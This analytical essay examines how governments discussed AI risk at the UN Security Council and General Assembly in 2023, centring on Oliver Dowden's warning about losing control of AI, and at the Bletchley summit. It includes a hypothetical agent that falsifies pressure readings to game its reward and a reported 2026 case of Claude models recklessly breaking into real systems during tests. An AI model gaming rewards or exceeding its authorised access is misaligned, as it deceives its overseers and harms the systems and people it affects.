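Ecuador's ambassador, Hernán Pérez Loose, was the only government speaker to mention alignment. He explained it as the question of how to ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us", and called this "the challenge that lies ahead of us today". He then said that Einstein, Oppenheimer and Von Neumann had asked themselves the same question. Those scientists worried mainly about what governments would do with their discoveries, which is closer to misuse than to misalignment. Pérez Loose seems to have conflated the two problems, so Ecuador is the least certain of the three cases.

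He argued that countries needed a legally binding framework because ethical principles were "indispensable but not sufficient". He also wanted to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that people could not keep under sufficient control. Nobody else called unconditionally for binding international rules on AI in general.

### The states that spoke of misuse

Neither the United States nor France mentioned loss of control, though both were British allies with strong AI industries. Jeffrey DeLaurentis, the American deputy ambassador, listed disinformation, bias, cyber operations and human rights abuses, and said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He described the Biden administration's existing work, including voluntary guidelines for managing AI risks and a White House meeting with leading companies on 4 May. He asked other states to endorse an American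 declaration on military AI, which would keep its use accountable to a human chain of command.

Nicolas de Rivière, the French ambassador, thought the greatest danger was that generative AI would make information warfare cheap. He pointed to disinformation campaigns in Mali and the Central African Republic, and to others accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine. France was already dealing with these campaigns, and he had little reason to spend his few minutes on a more speculative danger.

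Albania's ambassador, Ferit Hoxha, said that some "more alarmist" people had gone as far as to warn of risks to civilisation. No speaker came closer to dismissing the idea, but Hoxha also noted that even the engineers who design AI models often do not fully understand how the models reach their results, and thought that this "rightly" raised serious questions. He considered deliberate harm much harder to prevent than bias, and his examples included new cyberweapons and advanced biological weapons. In December 2023 Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an informal Council meeting on AI's effects on disinformation and hate speech, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The topic fits what both had said in July.

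Twelve of the fourteen states, all except Brazil and Ecuador, mentioned disinformation or false information. Ten mentioned autonomous weapons or machines that kill on their own. This was awkward for Britain, which had called the meeting, because Cleverly did not name such weapons. UNA-UK's *UN Security Council holds first ever debate on AI, peace and security* (2023), from a British group that supports the UN, noted that he referred only briefly to accountability in battle, although Woodward had raised autonomous weapons earlier that month.

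For several states, access to AI mattered at least as much as its dangers. Gonçalves said that data, computing power, electricity and skills were unevenly spread around the world. He wanted a global digital pact under which advanced countries would share their knowledge. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant minister, wanted common rules "before it is too late", but warned that rigid ones would hold back emerging economies. Polyanskiy said that 89 per cent of Europeans had internet access, compared with 25 per cent of people in low-income countries. Security Council Report had predicted this concern about unequal access the day before the meeting.

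### Thanks and agreement

Diplomats usually thank the presidency, so thanks are weak evidence of support. Still, comparing the number of states that gave thanks with the number that shared the concern is informative.

| Measure | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Thanked or praised Britain for convening the meeting | Japan, Mozambique, United Arab Emirates, United States, Switzerland, Ghana, Malta, Gabon, Albania | 9 |
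| Treated loss of control or catastrophe as a real concern | China, Mozambique, Ecuador | 3 |
| Did both | Mozambique | 1 |

The first row could include two more members, which would bring the number to eleven. Pérez Loose stressed the theme's relevance and noted that Britain had proposed it, which is close to praise, and Zhang welcomed Cleverly to the chair. Brazil, France and Russia thanked Guterres or the invited speakers but not Britain. France probably left Britain out by accident when drafting its speech, since de Rivière did not complain about the meeting.

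The second row depends on what "frontier risk" means. If a state counts as agreeing with Britain when it mentioned any risk listed in Woodward's concept note, such as cyberattacks or disinformation, then thirteen of the fourteen agreed, and Ecuador may not have. Agreeing in this sense commits a government to very little, because most of these governments had worried about disinformation and cyberattacks long before anyone talked about frontier AI.

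Albania and Brazil saw that AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Albania's Hoxha mentioned biological weapons, and Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, was alarmed by news that AI-assisted systems could design poisonous compounds in hours, as well as new pathogens. With the three states that named loss of control or catastrophe, that makes five of fourteen. This is probably the fairest estimate of support for the agenda that Britain took to its summit, which covered both misuse and loss of control.

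Members agreed less about remedies. Glenn thought that all of them except Russia "seemed to endorse" the idea that the UN should provide a global framework for governing AI. This is accurate for China, Gabon and several others, but it overstates the United States' support, because DeLaurentis promised to work through UN bodies without proposing that they govern anything. Nobody explicitly supported the new UN entity that Guterres had welcomed about an hour earlier, or took up Yi's suggestion of a working group.

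### Should the Council discuss AI?

Brazil, Ghana and Russia all had doubts about the Security Council as a forum for discussing AI, but for different reasons. Brazil's França Danese opened with a paragraph about AI and global security, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it, to show how fast the technology was moving and how little anyone knew about where it would lead. He argued that AI was mostly a civilian technology, so its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses, and it was "premature" to see it mainly as a matter of peace and security. He warned the Council not to "overly securitize the topic" and said the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, was better suited to a long-term discussion.

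This reflects a practical worry that when governments treat a subject as a security matter, decisions about it tend to move to security officials and, at the UN, to the fifteen-member Security Council, which leaves out 178 member states. Brazil still saw a role for the Council. França Danese said it should "remain vigilant" and be ready to respond to incidents that involve AI.

Harold Agyeman, Ghana's ambassador, thanked Britain and listed ways in which AI could help peacekeepers and mediators. His only objection was that drawing up principles for AI "should not be the preserve of the Security Council", because the wider UN membership had an equal stake in the result. He added that it would be difficult to limit AI without global consensus. Rules written by fifteen states might not bind the country where a company chose to train its next model.

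Polyanskiy made the most hostile speech of the meeting. He said that the choice of the Council chamber was "not obvious to us", since AI was at an early stage and more about it was unknown than known. He complained that the British concept note gave no concrete arguments for a link between AI and international peace and security, only a "disparate set of technological trends". He said that experts would need years to establish the risks, and that specialised bodies were already discussing autonomous weapons and digital security, so duplicating their discussions would be counterproductive.

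Polyanskiy's criticism of the note was partly justified, since British officials never explained the danger to humanity that they reported in it. But they did give concrete links to the Council's work, suggesting that AI could help monitor compliance with the Council's sanctions and reporting that false information was already endangering its peacekeepers. Polyanskiy also weakened his own case by reading out a chatbot's answer when he had asked it whether AI threatened peace and security. The answer opened with the words "Artificial intelligence can pose certain threats" and covered cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation, but he then announced that AI agreed with him that the connection was "somewhat artificial".

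The complaint about duplication deserves some suspicion as well. UNA-UK called it "a common tactic used to stifle progress on issues" and noted that the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva had reached a dead end. Sending the subject back there would have stalled it. But Brazil also pointed to existing UN talks on digital security, and it had no obvious wish to stop them, so the argument is not always made in bad faith.

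Speaking for Russia, Polyanskiy also said that the main source of danger was "not with AI itself" but with its "unscrupulous champions" in the West, and accused American intelligence services of interfering in the work of technology companies. He wanted governments to lead on regulation, and opposed both "supranational oversight bodies for AI" and any attempt by one country to impose its rules on another. He was directly rejecting the kind of monitoring that Guterres had in mind. His position would also rule out most ways of checking that a state was not secretly building a dangerous system, since inspectors would need access to countries that might want to hide their work.

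Nobody answered Polyanskiy, who spoke last, and members had come with prepared statements anyway. But seven of them had already described a role for the Council. Malta's ambassador, Vanessa Frazier, made the strongest case, saying the Council had an "anticipatory role" and a responsibility to monitor developments and deal with threats in good time. Frazier's position treats uncertainty as a reason to start monitoring early, whereas Russia took it as a reason to wait. Hoxha also wanted the Council to help monitor and assess risks. DeLaurentis recalled that the Council had dealt with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses, and he wanted members to discuss when and how they should act against misuse.

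Pascale Baeriswyl, Switzerland's ambassador, offered a way to reconcile the two sides. She said the Council had a responsibility to follow AI and the threats it might pose, but should be guided by the General Assembly's work on the legal framework. Brazil and Ghana could probably have accepted this, since Brazil's França Danese wanted the Council to stay vigilant and Ghana's Agyeman wanted it to do more with technology in peacekeeping. Only Russia denied that the Council had a clear role in dealing with AI.

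Members proposed tasks for the Council that had little to do with loss of control. Takei wanted it to use AI to make its own work more efficient and transparent. Zhang suggested that it study AI in conflict situations, and Pérez Loose told it not to neglect the "robotization of conflicts". Mozambique, the most worried member, looked to a future treaty and proposed no task for the Council. Neither Britain nor the three states that took loss of control or catastrophe seriously asked the Council to do anything about it.

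The Council continued to discuss AI despite these doubts. The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024, and another debate followed in September 2025. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* reported that speakers at that debate warned of an existential threat, but one resulting from misuse or weaponisation. A year later, Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio had named loss of control to the Council as one of three major threats. Russia still objected to the forum, but its mission now argued that Western states dominated the Council and would use it to impose their own interests at the expense of more inclusive specialised bodies, according to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности*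 (2026) by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. This argument is closer to what Ghana and China had said in 2023 than to Polyanskiy's claim that AI had no real connection with peace and security.

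## Oliver Dowden's General Assembly speech and its case on loss of control

Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, addressed the General Assembly on 22 September 2023, about two months after Cleverly chaired the Security Council's meeting on AI. The United Nations' recording, *United Kingdom* (2023), lasts 19 minutes. Dowden began with the earthquake in Morocco, the floods in Libya, climate change, migration and the war in Ukraine, then spent the rest of the speech on AI. Cleverly had referred in July to "risks to humanity" without saying what they were. In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly* (2023), Dowden named the danger of "losing control of the machines themselves" and quoted a warning about human extinction.

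### The argument

Dowden moved back and forth between warnings, praise for AI and praise for Britain, but his speech does contain an argument. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who build frontier AI cannot explain why their systems do what they do, or predict what they will do.
2. AI companies aim to build superintelligence, and some of the people working on it think it is only a few years away.
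3. Companies and countries are racing each other, so nobody will be able to halt the technology.
4. Systems that people do not understand will therefore become much more capable, and rules written afterwards will come too late.
5. So governments must develop guardrails at the same time as companies develop the technology.
6. Some technology companies have "country-sized influence", so governments must act together.
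7. Companies cannot be left to judge their own systems, so states need the ability to test them independently.

Dowden attributed the first premise to "many" people before stating it as fact, and it has a good basis. Developers build a large language model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, not by writing the rules it follows, and they can inspect every number without learning why the model gave a particular answer. But "cannot predict" is too strong, because developers could forecast fairly well how much a larger model would improve at predicting text, though they were much worse at forecasting which new abilities it would gain or how it would behave in untested situations.

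The second premise was certainly true of OpenAI, whose leaders had published a post in May on governing superintelligence. The Spectator's *Mind games*, published the week before the Bletchley summit, also described superintelligence as the companies' stated goal and reported that some of their researchers thought it was much closer than the public knew.

These two premises alone do not establish a danger of losing control. Doctors prescribe some medicines without knowing exactly how they work, and nobody fears losing control of the medicines. To complete the argument, Dowden needed to add that a superintelligent system might pursue goals its makers never intended and might resist correction. He came close when he spoke of "agentic frontier AI" that would surpass "our collective intelligence" and defy understanding. Agentic systems carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions.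 Listeners who already knew the theory could fill in the rest, but most of the diplomats in the hall probably could not.

### Three sources of risk and three grave dangers

Dowden said the main risks of frontier AI would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He did not define these terms.

Misadventure, the least familiar of the three, means an accident, and it is easy to confuse with misalignment. Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to run its pumps. It would be misadventure if the agent flooded a street because of a broken sensor. It would be misalignment if the company rewarded the agent for cutting electricity bills and the agent learned to falsify the pressure readings so that it could pump less.

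According to Dowden, these risks arose because developers do not understand their own systems. This explanation fits misadventure and misalignment but only partly fits misuse, since a criminal wants a system that reliably does what he asks. Ignorance still contributes to misuse because a company that does not know what its model can do will not know which abilities to keep from criminals.

Later in the speech he listed the "most serious possible risks" that Britain wanted the summit to examine. He did not explain how any of them would arise, so the last column of the table below gives examples of how they could.

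| Danger | Main source | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker biosecurity | Misuse | A model helps somebody without specialist training to make a dangerous pathogen |
| Cyber attacks | Misuse | A model finds flaws in software for people who could not find them alone |
| Losing control of the machines | Misalignment | A capable agent pursues a goal nobody intended, and people cannot correct or stop it |

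Two of the three dangers mainly involve misuse, as do all four present dangers Dowden mentioned: teenagers hacking bank details, terrorists targeting government systems, criminals deceiving voters with deepfakes, and states suppressing their own people. But unlike Cleverly, he gave loss of control the same standing as two threats that security officials already took seriously.

### Summits and tests, but no new UN body

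Dowden proposed two remedies. The first was for governments to meet, beginning at Bletchley, where he hoped they would reach "a common understanding of these most extreme risks". He thought AI was developing too fast for even an annual meeting to be enough.

The second was testing. Dowden said technology companies "must not mark their own homework". He presented Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce as the first body of its kind to develop safe external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses. He wanted it to become a permanent institution "with an international offer", but did not say what the offer would include, for example whether other governments could see the results or have their staff trained. He applauded companies' voluntary commitments and did not propose a legal duty for them to hand over their models.

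Dowden said Britain would work with "like-minded allies in the United Nations" and through the G7's Hiroshima process, the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD. He did not propose a new UN body. Three days earlier, in the same debate, Guterres had said he would appoint his advisory body that month, repeated his three possible models for a global AI entity and called for a Global Digital Compact. Dowden mentioned none of this, although he described AI as a "bracing test for the multilateral system".

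Dowden admitted that governments might not yet know "even the fora" in which to deal with the risks. That was fair in September 2023, and it left Britain free to start with its own summit. He also said it was important to build testing capacity in "liberal, democratic countries". This raises a harder problem, because a government outside that group, such as China's, would have to trust tests run by its rivals.

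### Was there an "expert consensus"?

Dowden expected some listeners to dismiss his warnings as science fiction. He answered them by quoting the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Dowden said that governments that ignored "this expert consensus" would endanger all their citizens.

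Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers who had signed the statement on the day it was published. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Several professors at Chinese universities also signed, as did a former UN disarmament chief and Yi Zeng, who warned the Security Council that July about the risk of extinction.

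The word "consensus" overstated the agreement among researchers. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led Meta's AI research, had not signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. He called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", according to the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). No leader at Meta had signed either, as the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged. *Existential risk I don't get it*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the computer scientist Chris Manning in support of the view that a "large, quiet majority" in the field did not share these fears. He may have been right, but it is hard to count researchers who do not state their views publicly.

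The organisers had not claimed a consensus themselves. They wanted to open up discussion and draw attention to "the growing number of experts" who took the most severe risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that the text was short to unite people who disagreed about the specific risks and what to do about them.

The 22-word statement gives no probability, date, cause or remedy. Someone could sign it out of fear that terrorists would use AI to design a plague, without believing that machines would ever escape human control. It therefore gives only indirect support to Dowden's concern about loss of control, the most unusual item on his list.

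Surveys are a better guide to what researchers think, because they do not rely on people coming forward to sign something. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which covers a permanent loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At least half of them put the probability at 5% or lower, while a minority gave much higher figures that raised the mean. The typical respondent thought such a catastrophe was unlikely but possible.

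It is also unclear how much weight the opinion of AI researchers in general should carry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. This equally weakens Manning's appeal to a majority and Dowden's appeal to a consensus.

Dowden could have made his case without a consensus. He wanted governments to prepare for a danger, and they already prepare for many that most experts consider unlikely in any given year. If the harm would be large enough, even a small chance of it deserves attention. The philosopher Huw Price made a similar argument in *Big bang, low bar*, his reply to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The phrase "many leading experts", from Britain's July concept note, would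 have been accurate and served Dowden just as well. A month after the speech, his own government reported in a discussion paper that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely.

Other critics distrusted the signatories' motives. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the industry leaders on the list were best placed to use AI to gain wealth and power, and that the regulation they wanted would entrench them further. This is a good reason to be careful with company heads' advice, but it does not explain why Hinton signed, having left Google that month to speak more freely, or why so many academics with no company to protect also signed. Dowden's demand for outside testing partly addressed the concern.

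Dowden's remarks can now be compared with actual incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The company concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly to complete their tasks, and that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight, so the cases support Dowden's remarks on misalignment and unpredictability more than those on loss of control.

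### Could governments have slowed AI down?

Dowden rejected "the entreaties we saw from some experts earlier in the year" and said he did not believe "we can hold back the tide". He was probably referring to an open letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 technologists and researchers asked for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. He thus treated the March letter as a plea that governments could safely ignore, although he treated another open letter as a consensus. He had some reason to treat them differently, since few people at the leading laboratories had signed the March letter, and a pause is a much bigger request than the other letter's, which was for a place on a list of priorities.

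Lazar and colleagues, by contrast, considered the future of AI "fundamentally within our collective control", perhaps more so than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, and asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted godlike AI. In 2023 The Spectator Australia published a proposal to slow AI development by capping the computing power that companies use to train models. Such a cap is at least conceivable, because training a frontier model takes very many specialised chips, which are harder to hide than software.

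Dowden's third premise is also hard to reconcile with his fifth. If competition is too fierce for any agreement to slow anyone down, it may also be too fierce for guardrails, since a guardrail that stops a company from releasing an unsafe model delays that company. Governments that can cooperate well enough to impose serious tests might also manage to agree on a slower pace.

In Dowden's defence, tests cost companies far less than a halt, so companies in a race might accept tests but not a halt. A country that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals, and Guterres had noted in July that AI tools can cross borders almost without trace, which would make any pause hard to verify. These are good reasons to expect a pause to fail, but they do not show that it was impossible.

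AI development has continued at great speed since 2023, as Dowden predicted, but Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, no longer treats the pace as beyond anyone's influence. In its 2026 assessment, the company supported "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development" so that safety research could keep up.

### Did warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

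Critics made this charge as soon as the extinction statement appeared. Vice's *AI CEOs say AI poses risk of extinction* reported that Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought the statement looked like "a media stunt" that drew attention away from harms such as bias and the pollution of the information ecosystem. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Hanna and Bender argued that research and policy should focus on "not using this technology to hurt people". Critics were still making the argument in November 2025, when Meredith Whittaker told the Web Summit in Lisbon that AI was "already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes her remark with approval.

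Lazar and colleagues argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres. If the signatories thought the danger was a long way off, then harms that were already happening deserved priority. Lazar and colleagues also argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do anything a rogue AI might do, and do it sooner.

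The dilemma leaves out the case Dowden had in mind, in which the danger is several years away but preparing for it also takes several years. The British taskforce had needed months just to hire its first researchers, and nobody had settled how to test a model for loss of control. The point about rogue humans is stronger. It is some reason to put misuse first, but not to ignore misalignment, and Dowden had put two kinds of misuse at the top of his list anyway.

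In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings distract people, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Those who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms.

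This is strong evidence against the idea that a member of the public has a limited capacity for worry. It is weaker evidence about ministers, who have limited money, staff and legislative time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on funding and on the political agenda as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

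Some critics also claim that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI seem powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then gave people more reason to worry.

There is little sign that extreme risks were crowding out other concerns at the UN. In July almost every government that answered Cleverly had mentioned disinformation, and few had treated loss of control as a serious danger. Dowden was adding a neglected subject, and he said only that the focus on risks had to "include" advanced systems. The criticism fits the summit better, since a two-day meeting about frontier AI has little time for anything else. It also fits his choice of present harms, which left out bias, job losses and the treatment of the workers who label data, none of which depends on malicious use.

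A House of Lords committee later took a position between the two camps. It considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but concluded that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The paper itself objects to rich countries deciding which danger matters most.

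Ministers from poorer countries were making a similar complaint in New York that September. Olatunbosun Tijani, Nigeria's communications minister, said at a side event that the biggest question for Nigeria and the global South was whether they would get to use AI to lift their economies at the same pace as the West. He said even the conversation on governance "has been led from the West" (AP's *AI is on the world's mind* reported his remarks). Dowden had called AI a "democratising tool, open to everyone", but he offered no money, computing power or training to make it one.

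### How the press reported the speech

Journalists and UN press officers gave different impressions of what Dowden had said. The British news agency PA led with loss of control. In its report, which LBC published as *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023), PA wrote that Dowden "laid out a dystopian future". The Associated Press emphasised Britain's promotion of itself. Its report, which Newsday (2023) published, began with Britain presenting itself as "a ready leader" on AI and went on to describe what the EU and the UN were doing. It mentioned deepfakes and cyber attacks but neither loss of control nor the extinction statement.

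UN News mentioned loss of control, but wrongly listed it with hacking and deepfakes as an example of misuse. Its headline also used the phrase "AI stress test", but the phrase in the published speech is "bracing test". The United Nations' *Weighing Benefits, Risks of Digital Revolution, Speakers in General Assembly Urge Action* includes an overview of the day's debate, which presents Dowden "on a positive note" as the speaker who thought AI could help with every problem before the Assembly. That is accurate, but the overview doesn't mention that he also raised the possibility of losing control of AI.

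Sunak said his diary kept him from attending the Assembly, and critics accused him of snubbing it, PA reported. Dowden told the Assembly that the Prime Minister had put AI safety "at the forefront of his ambitions", which would have been more persuasive from Sunak himself. Dowden also had to spend part of his visit defending Sunak's decision to relax several climate targets, which had drawn criticism at the Climate Week events alongside the Assembly.

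That defence appeared in a joint interview, mostly about China, that Dowden and Cleverly gave to the Financial Times. The government had first described the Bletchley summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries" and had then invited Beijing. Some Conservative MPs objected, particularly after news that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China. Dowden said he was clear about the security implications, but told the newspaper, "I don't think we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China." Cleverly said nobody could pretend China would not be active in AI.

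Neither minister said how much of the summit China would attend, and Dowden was still "working through" the details. Four days before the speech, the state-run China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) had blamed the hesitation on "anti-China forces" in London. On 26 October Dowden confirmed that China had accepted the invitation, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023).

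The Financial Times also quoted the extinction sentence as if the words were Dowden's own, though he had read it out as the view of hundreds of experts. The error did not distort his position much, since he had told governments that they ignored those experts at their citizens' peril, but it shows how easily the press could present a warning he had quoted as British policy.

### How other governments responded

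No government seems to have endorsed the speech during the debate. None of the other speakers in *UNGA general debate speeches on AI*, a collection on LessWrong of what leaders said about AI that week, mentions Dowden or the British summit. This is weak evidence of disagreement, given how the general debate works, but it does mean that Britain could not point to a supporter.

Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, came closest to Dowden's position. After listing lost jobs, crime and AI-driven wars, he warned of a possibly greater threat, that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans", and asked the leading nations to address these dangers quickly and together (Digital Watch Observatory, *Imagine world of AI*). Netanyahu spoke earlier the same day, so he was not echoing Britain. Joe Biden had said on 19 September that people must govern the technology and not "the other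 way around", and Guterres had warned that generative AI might lead humanity "into more danger than we can control". Dowden's concerns were therefore less isolated in September than Britain's had been in the Council in July, though nobody credited him.

Before Dowden spoke, Robert Abela, Malta's prime minister, complained of "deluded media headlines about the machines taking over". He called for global action on AI but objected to fear, which he thought would discourage governments from using AI to improve public services.

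Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, spoke after Dowden and described AI agents that would soon negotiate with one another and with people, but he quoted Guterres on the dangers. He worried most about weapons that would leave leaders almost no time to decide, and he wanted a global dialogue to begin at the United Nations. Ralph Gonsalves of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines listed AI and climate change among human-made dangers that had reached unprecedented levels, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Digital on Days 4 and 5 of UNGA78* (2023).

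More than 20 speakers raised AI in the debate, up from three in 2017, by AP's count, but most delegations had other priorities. UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023) reported that UN staff had analysed the speeches of all 178 leaders and ministers and found that the universal concerns were climate, development and peace. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Assembly that the climate crisis was taking attention that AI might otherwise have had.

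Most governments that wanted international action on AI looked to the UN for it. Slovenia, Monaco and Singapore welcomed Guterres's advisory body, and South Korea offered to work closely with it. Spain volunteered to host a future international AI agency, the Holy See supported creating one, and China wanted the UN to be the main channel for agreeing rules.

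## The Bletchley summit and its relation to the UN

On the first day of the AI Safety Summit, held on 1–2 November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including Britain, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI. Britain had not asked for an agreed text of this kind in either UN forum. The declaration has no legal force, but British diplomats who raised the control of AI could now quote a text that the United States and China had both accepted, whereas Dowden had only had an open letter to quote.

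### The wording on control and alignment

British officials had little agreed language to start from. Their paper on the summit's scope, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), said that AI safety had no "universally agreed definition".

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the governments recognised that frontier AI might bring substantial risks through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This wording connects misalignment with loss of control. People may struggle to control a system because it does not pursue what they intend. Dowden had left his listeners to make that connection.

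The Bletchley Declaration's phrase "issues of control" is much weaker than Dowden's "losing control of the machines themselves", because it could describe a chatbot that ignores an instruction as well as a system that nobody can switch off. A few lines later, the governments used stronger language, warning of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They thus accepted that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm even without deliberate misuse. The declaration does not contain the terms "loss of control", "existential" or "extinction".

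The Bletchley Declaration gave the same reason for concern as Dowden, that the abilities of frontier AI models are poorly understood and hard to predict. But its signatories worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where it is easier to imagine people misusing a model than a model disobeying people. The declaration also called bias, privacy, fairness and human rights "critically important" and included a passage on the needs of developing countries. A government that cared mainly about those subjects could endorse it without a firm view on alignment. That breadth probably helped Britain get so many different governments to agree, and it makes their agreement on control harder to interpret.

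Governments at Bletchley made modest promises to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies "based on national circumstances", support a research network and meet again in 2024.

Sunak (2023) announced in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that every nation represented had signed the declaration. The British lists do not fully support this. Mexico is missing from the declaration's list of countries represented, but it appears on the list attached to an agreement of 2 November 2023 about a scientific report. New Zealand was among the confirmed attendees on 31 October 2023 but did not join the declaration until 23 October 2024, perhaps because it was between governments during the summit.

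### Loss of control in the summit's discussions

Britain used the stronger term in its own account of the meeting, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It recorded that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", but disagreed about which risks should come first. Some suggested that AI's effects on society might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality, and many wanted governments to deal with present and future risks together. Because Britain wrote the summary as host, it is weaker evidence than the declaration of what other governments believed.

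Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the session on loss of control. According to the session notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants thought the models of the day were fairly easy to control, because they needed human prompting, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the outside world. They thought future models would probably improve on all three. Nobody knew whether developers could ever build a system that substantially evaded human control, and there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat.

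The same notes raise the possibility of "greater restrictions upon, or potentially even a pause in" some frontier development. Six weeks earlier, Dowden had told the General Assembly that nobody could hold back the tide. The government published the notes as host and said they were not its policy, but it gave the idea of a pause more consideration at the summit than it had at the UN.

Participants also proposed several stricter policies but left them for later summits. Some wanted to make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. Others suggested that governments presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, or require an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

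British ministers varied in how much they said about loss of control, even during the two-day summit. Sunak referred in his closing speech to "the most extreme risks of even losing control of AI completely". On the second day, Dowden chaired a session on international priorities up to 2028, and Cleverly and Donelan led another on where AI was doing most good. The notes on these sessions in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) cover opportunities, public trust and skills but don't mention loss of control, although Dowden had himself raised the danger at the General Assembly.

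*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the summit with bringing long-term risks to the forefront and calls it "a substantive contribution" to global AI governance. The first judgement fits the programme, since three of the opening day's eight roundtables dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control.

### The dispute over China's invitation

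Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, joined the Conservatives who objected to China's invitation. The week before the summit, she wrote to Sunak that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation and asked him to withdraw it. She accused Beijing of using technology to oppress millions and argued that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed", as HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* reported. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023).

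Ministers had already said in a written answer of 17 October that they would engage with China where it served the national interest, and that they could not protect the British public from AI if they left China out (UK Parliament, 2023). Sunak said in London on 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers (LBC, *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*). He added that inviting China might not have been easy, but it was right.

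Truss's doubt about compliance would have mattered more if Bletchley had produced obligations. China promised only to study risks and write policies of its own choosing, a promise that would be hard to break. Her objection is more relevant to sensitive information, and Britain did limit China's involvement in that area. On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed to test new models before release. It consisted of G7 and EU countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and leading companies, according to an AFP report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. Sunak called the countries "like-minded governments", a phrase Britain had originally used for the whole summit.

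The testing plan also clarifies Dowden's vague "international offer". Under the UK government's *Safety Testing Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes* (2023), governments would share test results, if they could do so safely, with other countries where a company planned to deploy the model. A country outside the group might therefore receive the results without having any say in what was tested.

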